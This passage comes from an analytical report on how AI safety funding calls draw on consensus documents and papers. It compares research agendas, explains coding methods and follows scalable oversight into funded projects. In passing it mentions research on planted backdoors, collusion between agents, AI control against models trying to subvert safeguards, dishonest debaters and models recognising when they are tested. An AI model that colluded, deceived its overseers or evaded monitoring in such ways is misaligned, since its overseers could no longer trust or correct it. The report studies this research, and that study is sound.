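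Boswell also suggests ways to tell these uses apart. Officials who want research to improve their decisions will pay close attention to its content and have no particular need to publicise that they used it, while officials who want legitimacy will make sure people notice. An ordinary citation in a call is only weak evidence of seeking legitimacy, because acknowledging sources is normal. It would be more suspicious if a funder named a consensus document in its press release and a minister's speech but not in the detailed guidance for applicants.

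Boswell tested these ideas on the European Migration Network, which the European Commission set up in 2002, officially to supply research for better immigration policy. Some of its studies came too late to do that, including one on asylum reception that was published when the relevant directive was already in force. Few staff in the responsible directorate knew the studies, apart from those coordinating the network. The people running the network emphasised its usefulness for policy, while senior officials were more interested in research that would support the Commission's preferences.

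A funder may be divided in the same way. A scientist could take two areas from a consensus document, and a communications officer could add a citation to make the whole call look authoritative. The funder would then have no single motive. Besides reading documents, Boswell interviewed people and observed meetings, which outsiders studying a funding call can rarely do.

### The 2026 call for multi-agent safety research

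The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 call, *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, is unusually explicit about where its ideas came from. The foundation announced the fund jointly with Google DeepMind, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with support from Google.org. The money is for research on the risks that arise when many AI agents, deployed by different people and companies, interact. Applicants could request up to $1 million each until 8 August 2026.

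Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* sets out four clusters of research: realistic testbeds, the science of agent networks, the infrastructure through which agents interact, and methods to oversee and control them. The funders write that the call was "inspired by three recent papers".

| Paper | Which funder it came from | Main idea, as the funders summarise it |
|---|---|---|
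| "Distributional AGI Safety" | Google DeepMind | Highly capable AI may emerge from networks of specialised, less capable systems |
| "Scaling Trust" | ARIA | Infrastructure for secure contracts between agents, without intermediaries, could preserve pluralism and allow new forms of coordination |
| "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" | Cooperative AI Foundation | Interacting agents can fail in ways that single agents do not, for example through collusion |

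All three papers came from organisations behind the call. None came from Schmidt Sciences, which manages the call, but according to its page, the call advances two of Schmidt Sciences' own research programmes.

The statement is good evidence that the main ideas came from inside the group of funders, because staff who wanted to present their choices as the whole field's view would more naturally have named an outside document, as the Canadian calls that cite the International AI Safety Report do. The three papers also aren't consensus documents like that report, so the call is more useful for understanding citations than for studying how calls borrow from a consensus.

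It is less clear that the papers themselves made a difference. We would expect to see one paper from each of three partners if the papers inspired the call, since organisations that fund this topic are likely to have written about it. We would also expect this if the partners had agreed to credit one another, so the pattern hardly helps to separate the two explanations. If the Cooperative AI Foundation had never published its report, its staff would probably still have held most of the same views and brought them to the discussions. The papers and the call may both reflect the same priorities.

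"Inspired" is also vague. It could mean that the papers motivated the whole project, which would be a very major influence in the terms of Teplitskiy and colleagues' survey. Even that would leave open how the funders chose each research area. Some connections are easy to guess. The funders' summary of the foundation's report mentions collusion, and the call asks for methods to detect it. Their summary of ARIA's thesis is about contracts, and the call has a topic on how agents can make credible commitments.

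Other choices are harder to trace to the three papers. The funders call the lack of realistic testbeds the "first major bottleneck" and give special emphasis to work on it, but their summaries of the papers don't mention testbeds. They favour stress-testing and strengthening existing infrastructure over replacing it, although ARIA's thesis, as they summarise it, is about what infrastructure for contracts could make possible. They rule out work on power concentration while acknowledging its relation to multi-agent safety. The statement of inspiration doesn't explain these decisions. It also leaves out who drafted the agenda, whether the partners planned the call before the papers were finished, and what they considered and dropped.

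Some of the less prominent citations give applicants more direction. The thirteen earlier works that the funders list after the three papers, "among many others", are background. But under collective agency, the question of when a group of agents acts like a single one, the funders cite two proposals as examples of work that is too demanding or too abstract to use in practice, so an applicant on that topic has to improve on them. For scalable oversight, they refer applicants to one section of a 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues, whose methods they want extended to groups of agents.

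None of the three papers cited as inspiration has a formal role in selection. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, reviewers consider whether a proposal engages with the intention behind the call's own research agenda, as well as the proposal's quality, feasibility and cost. Other criteria include whether commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem anyway. An applicant could do well on all of these without having read the three papers, though the papers might help them work out what the funders intended.

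### Is it wrong to cite for legitimacy?

The main objection to citing for legitimacy is that it makes one funder's judgement look like a field's. A researcher whose topic is missing may conclude that most experts consider it unimportant, when in fact a few programme officers left it out. Another funder may copy the list, believing it has wide support. The Singapore Consensus is especially easy to use this way because it covers so much and doesn't rank its topics. A funder could choose almost any three of them and truthfully cite the document for each, but it would not support the decision to leave out the rest. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* recounts a similar warning about social research from a 1979 article, in which Weiss said that advocates of almost any policy could find some research to support it.

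Staff may cite a document simply because they agree with it. If they reached the same conclusions independently, the call is a separate endorsement of those research areas, which a borrowed list would not be. Such a citation is defensible only if the funder describes the relationship accurately. In that case, "the Singapore Consensus also recommends these areas" is fair, but "we based these areas on the Singapore Consensus" would be false. Many calls use vaguer phrases, such as "in line with" or "informed by", which readers can easily take to mean more than the staff intended.

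A citation also lets readers check whether the consensus document supports the funder's list, which they couldn't do if the funder had just asserted that experts agree. But finding the areas in the document doesn't show whether the staff chose them first, which is the objection. Applicants with a deadline have little reason to check even whether the areas are there.

The third reply is that a symbolic use can constrain the funder later. Once a funder has publicly relied on a consensus document, applicants and journalists can ask why its next call departs from it. Boswell's case partly supports this. The Commission at first seemed to value the migration network mainly for the credibility it brought, but from about 2004 it began to choose topics useful for upcoming decisions, and the member states approved the new emphasis. However, Boswell attributed the change partly to trial and error and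 found that officials outside the network still made little use of its studies. Constraint is therefore possible, but this case is weak evidence that it usually follows symbolic use.

The objection seems strongest when a funder cites a broad document to support a narrow selection of research areas and implies that the experts made that selection. A funder can avoid this with almost no effort by stating which areas came from the document, which its own staff chose, and why it left out the others.

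## What can be learned by comparing the two lists of research areas?

A funding call may closely resemble a consensus document that it never mentions. Any two lists of AI safety research areas would have some overlap, so comparing these two helps only if we can tell how much of their similarity goes beyond that.

### How to build a crosswalk

A crosswalk is a table that matches each research area in one document to its nearest counterpart in another. Anyone can draw one up in an afternoon, but other people have little reason to trust it unless the investigator takes some precautions:

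1. Split both documents into items, and fix the level of detail before looking for matches. The Singapore Consensus has 13 headings in its table of contents and 25 numbered entries at its lowest level. "Scalable oversight" is neither of these, since it is a single paragraph inside one of the 25.
2. Write rules for what counts as a match. A simple set has three grades: full if two items ask the same main question, partial if they share some ground, and none. The rules should also settle awkward cases, such as whether "activation monitoring", which uses a model's internal signals to catch harmful behaviour, matches "interpretability".
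3. Give the items to two coders who work separately and don't know which document the call cites. Remove titles, funders' names and references first, and mix in items from a rival list. A coder who knows that the call cites the Consensus will tend to find matches with the Consensus.
4. Measure how often the coders agree, before they talk to each other.
5. Settle the disagreements and fill in the table, including the items that have no counterpart.

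Two coders who each match most of the items will often agree by luck, so the plain percentage of agreement is too flattering. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each finds a match. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

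Suppose a call has 20 items and each coder matches 16 of them to a consensus document. Both coders match 15 of the same items and neither matches 3, so they agree on 18 and observed agreement (pₒ) is 0.9. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, so kappa is 0.22 divided by 0.32, or about 0.69, which most researchers would accept.

If each coder instead matches 19 of the 20 items, but they disagree about which item doesn't match, they still agree on 18 items. Yet chance agreement rises to 0.905 and kappa falls to about −0.05, even though the coders may be competent. Almost everything matches when two broad lists of AI safety research are compared, so kappa depends on one or two items. The coders' raw counts are therefore worth publishing as well.

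### Coverage means little without a rival list

Coverage is the share of the call's items that have a match in the consensus document. If 16 of 20 items match, coverage is 80%. That sounds like strong evidence of borrowing until someone repeats the comparison with a rival list, meaning another document of about the same date that the staff could have used. Suppose 15 of the 20 items match the rival list, and that the matches fall out like this:

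| Where the call's item appears | Items |
|---|---|
| In both the consensus document and the rival list | 14 |
| Only in the consensus document | 2 |
| Only in the rival list | 1 |
| In neither | 3 |

The 14 items found in both lists and the 3 found in neither can't show which list the staff used. Only the other three items can help, and two of them appear in one list and one in the other. The list with the 80% match therefore has only one more matching item than the other list.

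Even that small lead may mean little if the consensus document is longer. Suppose it has 60 items, 40 of which are missing from the rival list, and the rival list has 25 items, 5 of which are missing from the consensus document. Staff who picked 16 items at random from the consensus document would pick about 11 of those 40 on average, but the call has only 2. Staff who picked 15 at random from the rival list would pick 3 of its 5 exclusive items on average, and the call has 1. The rival list therefore looks like the more likely source, although it covers fewer of the call's items. Staff don't pick at random, and they may have deliberately avoided the consensus document's more unusual topics. But a long document will match almost any call, so an investigator should always check what share of each document's items appears in the call as well.

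The best rival source to compare is often the funder's own previous call, because staff usually have the old list open when they start a new one.

### Unusual matches count for more

To estimate how likely a match would be without borrowing, an investigator can count how many other lists from the same period contain the item. If 18 of 20 comparable lists include interpretability, the probability is about 0.9, so the ratio for a shared interpretability heading can't exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If only one list in 20 includes the item, which would justify the 0.05 used in the earlier worked example, the ratio could be as high as 20.

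A list can group topics distinctively even if every topic in it is common. The Consensus puts interpretability under verification, beside robustness testing and formal proofs, because it treats interpretability as a way to check whether a finished system meets its specification. Open Philanthropy gives model transparency its own cluster. A call that also put interpretability under verification would be a little more likely to have borrowed from the Consensus. Similar wording also makes borrowing a little more likely, as with an AI Singapore call whose vocabulary resembles that of the Consensus.

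A shared order is weaker evidence of borrowing than it seems. Five items can appear in 120 different orders, but writers tend to choose the same one because people measure a risk before they reduce it and build a system before they monitor it. A shared order is informative only where there was no obvious order to follow, such as in a list of unrelated example projects.

An omission is informative only if we had some reason to expect the missing item. Nearly every technical call leaves out policy research, so its absence from both a call and the Consensus is almost no evidence of borrowing. An omission would be more informative if a funder had supported hardware security for years, then dropped it from its next call after a new consensus document didn't mention it. Even then, the funder might have run out of good applicants, or another funder might have taken over the topic.

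### Tracing copied text by computer

Software can do part of this work using local sequence alignment, a method biologists developed to find related stretches of DNA or protein, which also finds passages that two texts share. The program adds points for each word that appears in both passages in the same order, subtracts points for each word that differs or is missing, and reports the stretches with the highest scores. Because the text around a stretch doesn't affect its score, the program can find one copied paragraph in a very long document.

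John Wilkerson, David Smith and Nicholas Stramp used the method in a 2015 article on the American Congress. They traced text from earlier bills into the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health care law, which let them follow ideas from bills that had never passed on their own. Legislation suits the method well because exact wording has legal force, which gives drafters good reason to copy word for word any provision they like.

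People who write funding calls have no particular reason to keep another document's wording, so a program that matches text can miss a shared idea. In the Consensus, Song and colleagues describe scalable oversight as "techniques that may allow less capable systems to oversee and control more capable ones". Schmidt Sciences' 2026 research agenda has "techniques that enable weaker supervisors to provide reliable signals despite the capability gap". A human coder would immediately mark these as the same topic. Suppose the program adds two points for each shared word and deducts one for each word that differs or is missing. Its best match is "techniques that", which scores four points, because extending the match to the next shared word, "to", would lose five points and gain two. Any sensible threshold would discard a match that short.

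The method also finds matches that don't matter, such as standard definitions, eligibility rules and the titles of widely cited papers. For example, Schmidt Sciences uses much the same selection criterion in its trustworthy AI call and the multi-agent call it manages: whether a proposal engages with the intention behind the agenda. A text-alignment program might well flag this match, but it only shows that Schmidt Sciences reuses its own wording.

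Embedding similarity copes better with paraphrase. A language model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

A value of 1 means the passages' vectors point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means the passages have little to do with each other. The two descriptions of scalable oversight would probably score highly, but so would almost any two competent descriptions of it, including ones written independently. The method measures whether passages are about the same thing, so a high score doesn't show that one came from the other.

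Comparing embeddings can also make a rejection look like an endorsement. Schmidt Sciences lists projects devoted entirely to interpretability as out of scope, and that line might get a high similarity score with the Consensus's section on interpretability just because the subject is the same.

Both methods are most useful for deciding what a person should read. A call paragraph's score of 0.82 against the Consensus would be hard to interpret alone. But if the same paragraph scored 0.80 against a rival list and 0.91 against the funder's previous call, we would know to read the previous call first.

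### Schmidt Sciences' 2026 agenda

Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) is a good test case because it appeared after the Singapore Consensus, covers many of the same topics, and has consequences for applicants. The accompanying call opened nine months after the Consensus, on 18 February 2026 according to Granted AI's grant listing, *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI RFP* (2026). In the call, Schmidt Sciences (2026) offers grants of up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another. The agenda defines the call's scope, and fit with it is the first selection criterion listed.

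The agenda's three sections divide into eight sub-areas and then into 38 groups of questions. The table below compares the eight sub-areas with the 2025 Consensus, Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research, and Schmidt Sciences' earlier texts. Open Philanthropy closed its call to most applicants on 15 April 2025, three weeks before Singapore published the Consensus. Schmidt Sciences' staff could therefore have taken any topic on Open Philanthropy's list from a source other than the Consensus.

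The two earlier texts are Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE-AI* (2024), a draft research agenda from September 2024, and Jean-Charles's *Call for Proposals* (2024), which advertised the programme to computer scientists that October. Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) is a call, launched on 13 March 2025, for work on models that do extra computation to reason before they answer.

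A single coder, who knew which document was which, did the coding for this report. It therefore falls short of the procedure described above, and kappa can't be calculated with only one coder. "Full" means the other text has an entry with the same main question. "Partial" means it covers some of the questions or treats the topic for a different purpose.

| Sub-area of the 2026 agenda | Consensus by Song and colleagues | Call by Open Philanthropy | Earlier texts by Schmidt Sciences |
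|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 What misalignment is, and how much exists today | Full: reward hacking; propensity assessment | Full: reward hacking of human oversight; black-box psychology of language models | Partial: reward gaming in reasoning models |
| 1.2 How training shapes what models learn and represent | Partial: studying goals; tracing behaviour to training data | Full: theory of inductive biases | Partial: how training bears on benchmark design |
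| 1.3 Scaling, emergence and forecasting risk | Partial: forecasting of capabilities and impacts | Partial: estimating rare misbehaviour | Full: scaling laws for safety |
| 2.1 A science of evaluation | Full: metrology; benchmarks | Partial: whether models can hide dangerous behaviour | Full: principled methods for making benchmarks |
| 2.2 Interventions that generalise | Partial: robustness training; model editing | Full: alternatives to adversarial training | Partial: interventions during reasoning |
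| 3.1a Oversight as a training signal | Full: scalable oversight | Partial: reward hacking of human oversight | Partial: scalable oversight, named without detail |
| 3.1b Oversight as control during deployment | Full: scalable oversight; AI control | Full: control evaluations | Partial: monitorable chains of thought |
| 3.2 Multi-agent risks | Full: robustness in multi-agent contexts | Partial: collusion, within control evaluations | Full: multi-agent systems |

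If partial matches count, all three comparison texts cover all eight of the agenda's sub-areas. If only full matches count, the Consensus covers five, Open Philanthropy's call four and the earlier texts three. The Consensus's lead of one sub-area depends on some debatable grades. For example, sub-area 2.2 got only a partial match because the Consensus's section on robustness training is largely about attackers who feed a model harmful inputs or tamper with it, while the agenda is more concerned with models that learn the wrong goals. Another coder could reasonably have graded it a full match.

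Three sub-areas match the Consensus better than they match Open Philanthropy's call: evaluation, oversight as a training signal, and multi-agent risks. Open Philanthropy had a separate call for capability evaluations, which partly explains the difference on evaluation. More importantly, evaluation and multi-agent risks were already in Schmidt Sciences' 2024 draft, so the staff didn't need the Consensus to suggest either topic. In that draft, Schmidt Sciences asked whether metrology, the science of measurement, could help quantify how safe a system is, and what a proof that one agent is safe implies about a group of agents.

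The remaining match is oversight as a training signal. Before the Consensus appeared, Schmidt Sciences had mentioned scalable oversight only in passing, as one of several "prominent and worthwhile areas of safety research". The 2026 agenda has two sub-areas on the topic, so this is the best place to look for the Consensus's influence. But the agenda calls it "amplified oversight" and gives "scalable oversight" only as another name. For an overview, it refers applicants to section 6.1 of a 2025 paper by Shah and others. This is almost certainly Google DeepMind's paper on technical safety, which Song and colleagues list among the texts they built the Consensus from. So a common source explains the match at least as well as borrowing does.

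### Looking for distinctive matches

Schmidt Sciences' staff could have known the Consensus well, since one of their colleagues contributed to it. If they had worked from it closely, some of its more unusual features might have appeared in the 2026 agenda, but few if any did. "Metrology", one of the Consensus's less common headings, is in Schmidt Sciences' 2024 draft but not in the 2026 agenda, so on this point the funder's language moved away from the Consensus after it came out. The agenda also has no counterpart to the Consensus's sections on societal resilience, hardware that can block unauthorised computation, or systems built to be guaranteed safe.

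The groupings differ too. The agenda's second section puts evaluation and interventions together, while the Consensus places evaluation under risk assessment and interventions under development. The agenda's third section combines oversight of superhuman systems with multi-agent risks, two topics that the Consensus also places in different areas. Schmidt Sciences explains that in both cases people can no longer reliably check a system's behaviour for themselves, whereas the second section assumes they can. Open Philanthropy's five clusters don't match the agenda's structure either.

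At least a dozen papers, matched by author and year, appear in both texts. For instance, both cite Sharma and others on the tendency of chatbots to flatter users. Most of these papers are very widely cited, so the overlap mainly shows that the writers belong to the same research community. One shared reference suggests independent reading. Song and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Jones and others to show that people can split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. Schmidt Sciences apparently cites the same paper, under collusion, for dangerous capabilities that emerge only when several AI systems are combined. Someone who had copied the reference from the Consensus would more likely have used it to support the same point.

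The word "trustworthy" is at most a weak hint in the other direction. Schmidt Sciences called its 2025 programme AI Safety Science and its 2026 programme the Science of Trustworthy AI, and the Consensus uses the same word in its definition of safe AI. But many organisations use the word, and the 2024 draft already said that nobody had a clear way to know whether a language model is "safe and trustworthy".

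If we start from the 25% prior in the worked example, this comparison should probably lower the probability of borrowing, but only a little, because staff can borrow without leaving distinctive matches.

### What the agenda excludes

Schmidt Sciences lists nine kinds of project that it won't fund under the call. Five of them are topics that the Consensus recommends or describes as worth more research:

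| Excluded from the 2026 call | Where the topic appears in the Consensus |
|---|---|
| Projects exclusively on interpretability | Verification |
| Finding jailbreaks without a link to the basic science of robustness | Robustness testing |
| Watermarking and other work on the authenticity of content | Ecosystem monitoring |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities that need security clearance or dangerous materials | Dangerous capability assessment |
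| Safeguards such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs | System monitoring |

These exclusions show that the staff didn't adopt the Consensus as a whole. They are weaker evidence about whether it influenced the remaining areas, because a funder can borrow some topics from a document and reject others.

Some of the exclusions are also narrower than they appear. The agenda directs applicants with interpretability projects to a separate pilot programme. Tel Aviv University's listing of that programme gives a budget of $300,000 to $1 million and describes its aim as detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour by AI models. So Schmidt Sciences was still supporting interpretability, but through a separate call. The limit on tests that need clearance may likewise be a practical matter for a private foundation.

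The call's exclusions also follow the funder's earlier position more closely than they follow the Consensus. Several go back to the 2024 draft, which ruled out policy research, catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, and red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to find its weaknesses. Schmidt Sciences classed red-teaming as "good and important engineering advances" and wanted to fund basic science. The same preference would explain why the 2026 call excludes jailbreak hunting unless it contributes to a science of robustness.

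Methods for making AI safer, such as better fine-tuning, moved the other way. Schmidt Sciences declined to fund new ones in 2024, but in 2026 "interventions that generalize" became one of the eight sub-areas. The funder seems to have been following its own plan rather than responding to the Consensus, which came out in between and devotes a third of its structure to building safer systems. The March 2025 call had already asked for ways to make reasoning models safer, two months before the Consensus, and the 2024 draft had said that such methods would probably become relevant in later stages of the programme.

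### The reference to "Bengio et al., 2024"

Neither the agenda nor the call mentions the Singapore Consensus or the International AI Safety Report. The closest thing is one citation of "Bengio et al., 2024" in the introduction, which supports the statement that researchers have limited ability to predict how models will behave in new conditions.

That description fits both the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, from May 2024, and *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published the same month. The *Science* paper is more likely, because the agenda mostly cites research papers and people tend to cite the report by its title or initials. Song and colleagues do this in the Consensus, where "Bengio-A" is the *Science* paper and "IAISR" is the report. The identification is only probable, because the agenda doesn't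 give a title.

Even if the cited work is the interim report, a background citation would hardly raise the probability that the report shaped the agenda. If it is the *Science* paper, the two documents share one more source, since the Consensus also used that paper.

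## How does a broad consensus category become a problem a funder will pay for?

A heading that appears in both a consensus document and a call leaves most of a research project undecided. Under "verification", for example, Song and colleagues include attacks on chatbots, mathematical proofs about AI-written code, failures that emerge when self-driving cars meet one another, and attempts to read a model's internal representations. A researcher who knew only that a funder wanted work on verification could propose any of these. Somebody has to turn the heading into a problem statement, meaning a research question specific enough for an applicant to propose a project and for a reviewer to assess it.

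### Six decisions between a heading and a grant

For example, one technique that Song and colleagues describe under verification is to plant a backdoor in a model and then test whether a safety method finds it. A hypothetical project on this topic would require at least six decisions.

| Decision | Invented project |
|---|---|
| Subproblem | Find backdoors that an attacker planted during training |
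| Method or discipline | Look for traces of the trigger in the model's internal signals |
| System to study | An openly available language model in which a second team has hidden 20 backdoors |
| Measure of success | Find at least 15 of the 20, with false alarms on no more than 1 in 100 clean models |
| Budget and duration | £300,000 over 12 months, for two researchers and their computing |
| Exclusions | Triggers that cause only harmless mistakes |

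The Singapore Consensus could have supplied the topic and the general idea of planting backdoors and then looking for them. Everything else would have to come from the funder, the applicant or the papers they had read.

The choice of discipline alone can produce a very different project. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the Alignment Project's research agenda, also has a topic on backdoors. Complexity theory is the study of how much computation a problem requires. The institute wants someone to identify a natural class of functions that people can efficiently defend against backdoors but that no efficient program could learn from examples. Such a project needs no language model or team of attackers, and it succeeds if the proof is correct. A crosswalk might well match both projects to the same line of the Consensus.

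### How UK AISI organised its agenda

The Consensus groups research by purpose, but UK AISI organised the Alignment Project's agenda by academic discipline, roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. The institute advises readers to go straight to the parts that interest them. It hoped to attract people who had never considered working on alignment, and a mathematician or an economist is more likely to recognise a problem stated in terms of their own field.

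The same topic can therefore appear more than once. For example, the complexity section treats scalable oversight as a matter of proofs, while UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* is concerned with measuring how well AI does on tasks that people lack the expertise, money or time to evaluate. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* treats alignment as something that can break when learning fails, as when a model does well on its training objective but acts unsafely in a new setting.

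The complexity section has nine topics and 34 numbered subproblems. Ten of the subproblems are about a single method called debate, five are about backdoors, and five are about the independence of evidence. The last topic, on entirely new approaches, has none. The institute warns readers not to take length as a sign of importance. In a version of the introduction posted on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, the Alignment Project says some areas got more detail because the staff or their collaborators had worked on them, and gives scalable oversight and debate as an example.

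In that version, the staff also explain how they chose areas. They "deliberately focused" on those they think the AI safety community underrates, and they hope the list is a novel contribution. A funder could identify underrated areas by looking for what a consensus document leaves out, but nothing in the agenda suggests that the staff did this. Taken at face value, their explanation counts against the idea that they picked areas because many experts had already endorsed them.

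Applicants didn't have to follow the agenda closely. In UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), one applicant calls the fund's two overall research questions "quite broad" compared with the listed priority areas, and asks whether grants are likely only within those areas. Part of the answer is in the agenda's introduction, where projects on the two questions are welcome even if they address none of the listed problems.

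### Does the agenda cite a consensus document?

Neither the introduction nor the complexity section cites the Singapore Consensus or the International AI Safety Report. The Consensus probably drew on two of the three outside lists that the institute recommends, those by Google DeepMind and Anthropic. If so, an applicant who followed the institute's advice would read some of the Consensus's sources without reading the Consensus itself.

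UK AISI's complexity section cites "Bengio et al., 2025" three times. A person or program counting citations could mistake this for the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, which would have the same short form. But the institute cites the work for a Bayesian version of scalable oversight, in which an AI reasons with explicit probabilities. That fits a different paper, in which Bengio and others propose a "Scientist AI" that would estimate how likely claims are to be true and would not pursue goals of its own.

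On the project's website, UK AISI writes that the range of backers reflects a "growing global consensus" that alignment is urgent, but it doesn't name a document. The news site DIGIT's account of the launch mentions the 2025 International AI Safety Report in a sentence about how fast AI is developing. Neither remark helps explain why the institute chose debate over some other topic.

### From "scalable oversight" to a funded project

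In their paragraph on scalable oversight, Song and colleagues describe two common approaches: giving the weaker overseer more computing power, and having several strong AI systems debate each other. They warn that these might not work for superhuman systems and list research directions, including "more effective AI debate protocols" and oversight that stays reliable despite systemic errors.

They cite a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei for the idea of debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer while a person judges. Irving was UK AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). The institute therefore didn't need the Consensus to learn about debate.

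In a debate, a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument whose flaw an equally capable opponent can't find in a reasonable time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) calls this a major obstacle. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution, prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, puts a probability on each. The method works only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion.

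Nine of UK AISI's ten subproblems on debate refer to this protocol. In the first, the institute notes that the computation the estimator needs depends on several factors, including the number of levels in the debate and the number of claims at each level. It asks for a proof that one of these factors is either unnecessary or unavoidable. A reviewer can tell whether a proposal addresses that question and, later, whether the project answered it. The phrase "more effective AI debate protocols" is too vague for a reviewer to judge either. Another subproblem, on systematic human error, resembles one of the directions in the Consensus, but for it the institute refers readers to a 2025 text by Irving.

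In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) explains how the institute's alignment team arrives at such subproblems. The team starts from a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, and breaks its broad claims into parts that people can work on in parallel. Pfau's talk is dated 23 April 2025, three days before the Singapore meeting.

A question this specific can also be answered. UK AISI asks whether stability is the right condition for prover-estimator debate, and Li and colleagues have made substantial progress towards an answer. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers support it, and one debater, Alice, asserts that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so Alice has misreported at least a sixth of all papers, which is at least a quarter of those she listed as supporting. Her opponent, Bob, therefore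 has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her by checking one of those at random. But if Alice asserts that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single misreported paper could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, Alice loses if she relies on an argument that fragile.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better on the same arguments if it can learn how the human judge decides only by asking the judge questions. Their condition is equivalent to stability. Regardless of who funded it, the work depends on a series of earlier papers about debate, and Brown-Cohen co-authored both this paper and the prover-estimator paper.

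*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) credits the "UK AISI alignment project" in its acknowledgements, so we can follow the heading through to a result. Its example is an AI that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and reports which laws the company broke. A legal expert could check the report by reading everything, but that would be very expensive. Guan and colleagues want a checker that consults the expert only a few times and doesn't need debate's assumption that one of the two AI systems is honest.

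Their method works if the AI's answer would stay the same even after changes to a small share of the expert judgements it relies on. It has three main steps:

1. The AI prepares a complete record of those judgements and proves that its answer follows from the record.
2. The checker picks some entries at random and puts them to the expert. If the answer is wrong, more than the permitted share of entries must be wrong too. With a share of 10%, 22 random checks would find an error about 90% of the time.
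3. Before each question, the checker returns the AI to a saved earlier state. The AI can't adjust its record to suit the questions, because it doesn't know what else the checker has asked.

To test this, Guan and colleagues replaced the expert with a small program that recognises handwritten digits. In the largest test, the full computation would have called that program about 67 million times, while the checker typically called it about 76 times. Excluding one-time preparation, checking took an eighth as long as doing the computation directly.

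| Decision | What the project settled | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Scalable oversight | UK AISI's agenda, and many texts before it |
| Subproblem | Check an answer without assuming that any AI is honest | A 2026 paper by Chen, Kalai and Xi, two of whom are also authors here |
| Discipline | Interactive proofs, a branch of complexity theory | The authors' own field, which is also in the agenda |
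| System to study | A computation that consults a digit classifier | An experiment in the 2018 debate paper |
| Measure of success | The chance of accepting a wrong answer, the number of consultations and the running time | Standard practice in research on proof systems |
| Budget and duration | Typically £50,000 to £1 million, and 6 to 24 months | The Alignment Project's guidance to applicants |
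| Exclusions | Proofs that work only if the judge's inner workings are known | UK AISI's alignment team |

The requirement in the last row rules out a lot, including some of the most famous theorems about interactive proofs. Nobody can write down the exact rule by which a human expert reaches a judgement, so Guan and colleagues need a proof that works for any rule. They support this requirement by quoting UK AISI's team.

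The Consensus comes closest to these details in a phrase about using trusted weaker systems to monitor untrusted smarter ones. Song and colleagues take that from a 2023 paper on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they try to subvert their safeguards. Nearly all of this project's content has a more likely source than the Consensus, but anyone who compared only the headings would count the project as a success for the Consensus.

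### What the funder adds after publishing the call

Some of a project's content is added after the call closes. According to UK AISI, first-round applicants wrote a problem statement of up to 500 words. Shortlisted applicants were then due to spend four weeks refining their proposals with a research sponsor. A panel that didn't include the sponsors assessed the refined proposals. A sponsor could suggest a different system to study or a better measure of success, and comparing the call with a consensus document would not reveal that change.

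UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, of which 101 reached the shortlist and 60 received grants. By then, new partners had raised the fund from £15 million to £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project if all of it went to them. The institute has since written that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

The published awards are far more specific than any consensus heading. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) describes a two-year grant for five full-time researchers to study whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them. Song and colleagues mention this only in passing, in a paragraph on another topic. The Consensus has no heading for optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training, but Eva Silverstein and Surya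 Ganguli at Stanford are testing one that should give more predictable results.

A third award matches the Consensus more closely. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, received a grant to develop Scientist AI, which Song and colleagues recommend by name. But they credit the idea to Bengio's 2025 paper, and LawZero would almost certainly have proposed it without the Consensus.

### Is turning a category into problems a use of the consensus?

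Someone who thinks the Consensus shapes funding could accept all of this and answer that a consensus document is meant to be translated into specific problems. A ministry that writes detailed regulations under a short law is still applying the law. Song and colleagues wanted to help scientists and policymakers talk to each other, not to write a grant programme. If a funder takes "scalable oversight" from their list and hires complexity theorists to work out the problems, it has used the document, even if the theorists make every later decision.

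This can be right under the counterfactual definition. A new funder with no AI specialists might first come across scalable oversight in the Consensus. If it would otherwise have funded something else, the document shaped its call, even though it supplied only two of the call's words. We would expect such a funder to have no earlier work on the topic and to treat the document's headings fairly evenly, since its staff would have no favourites among them.

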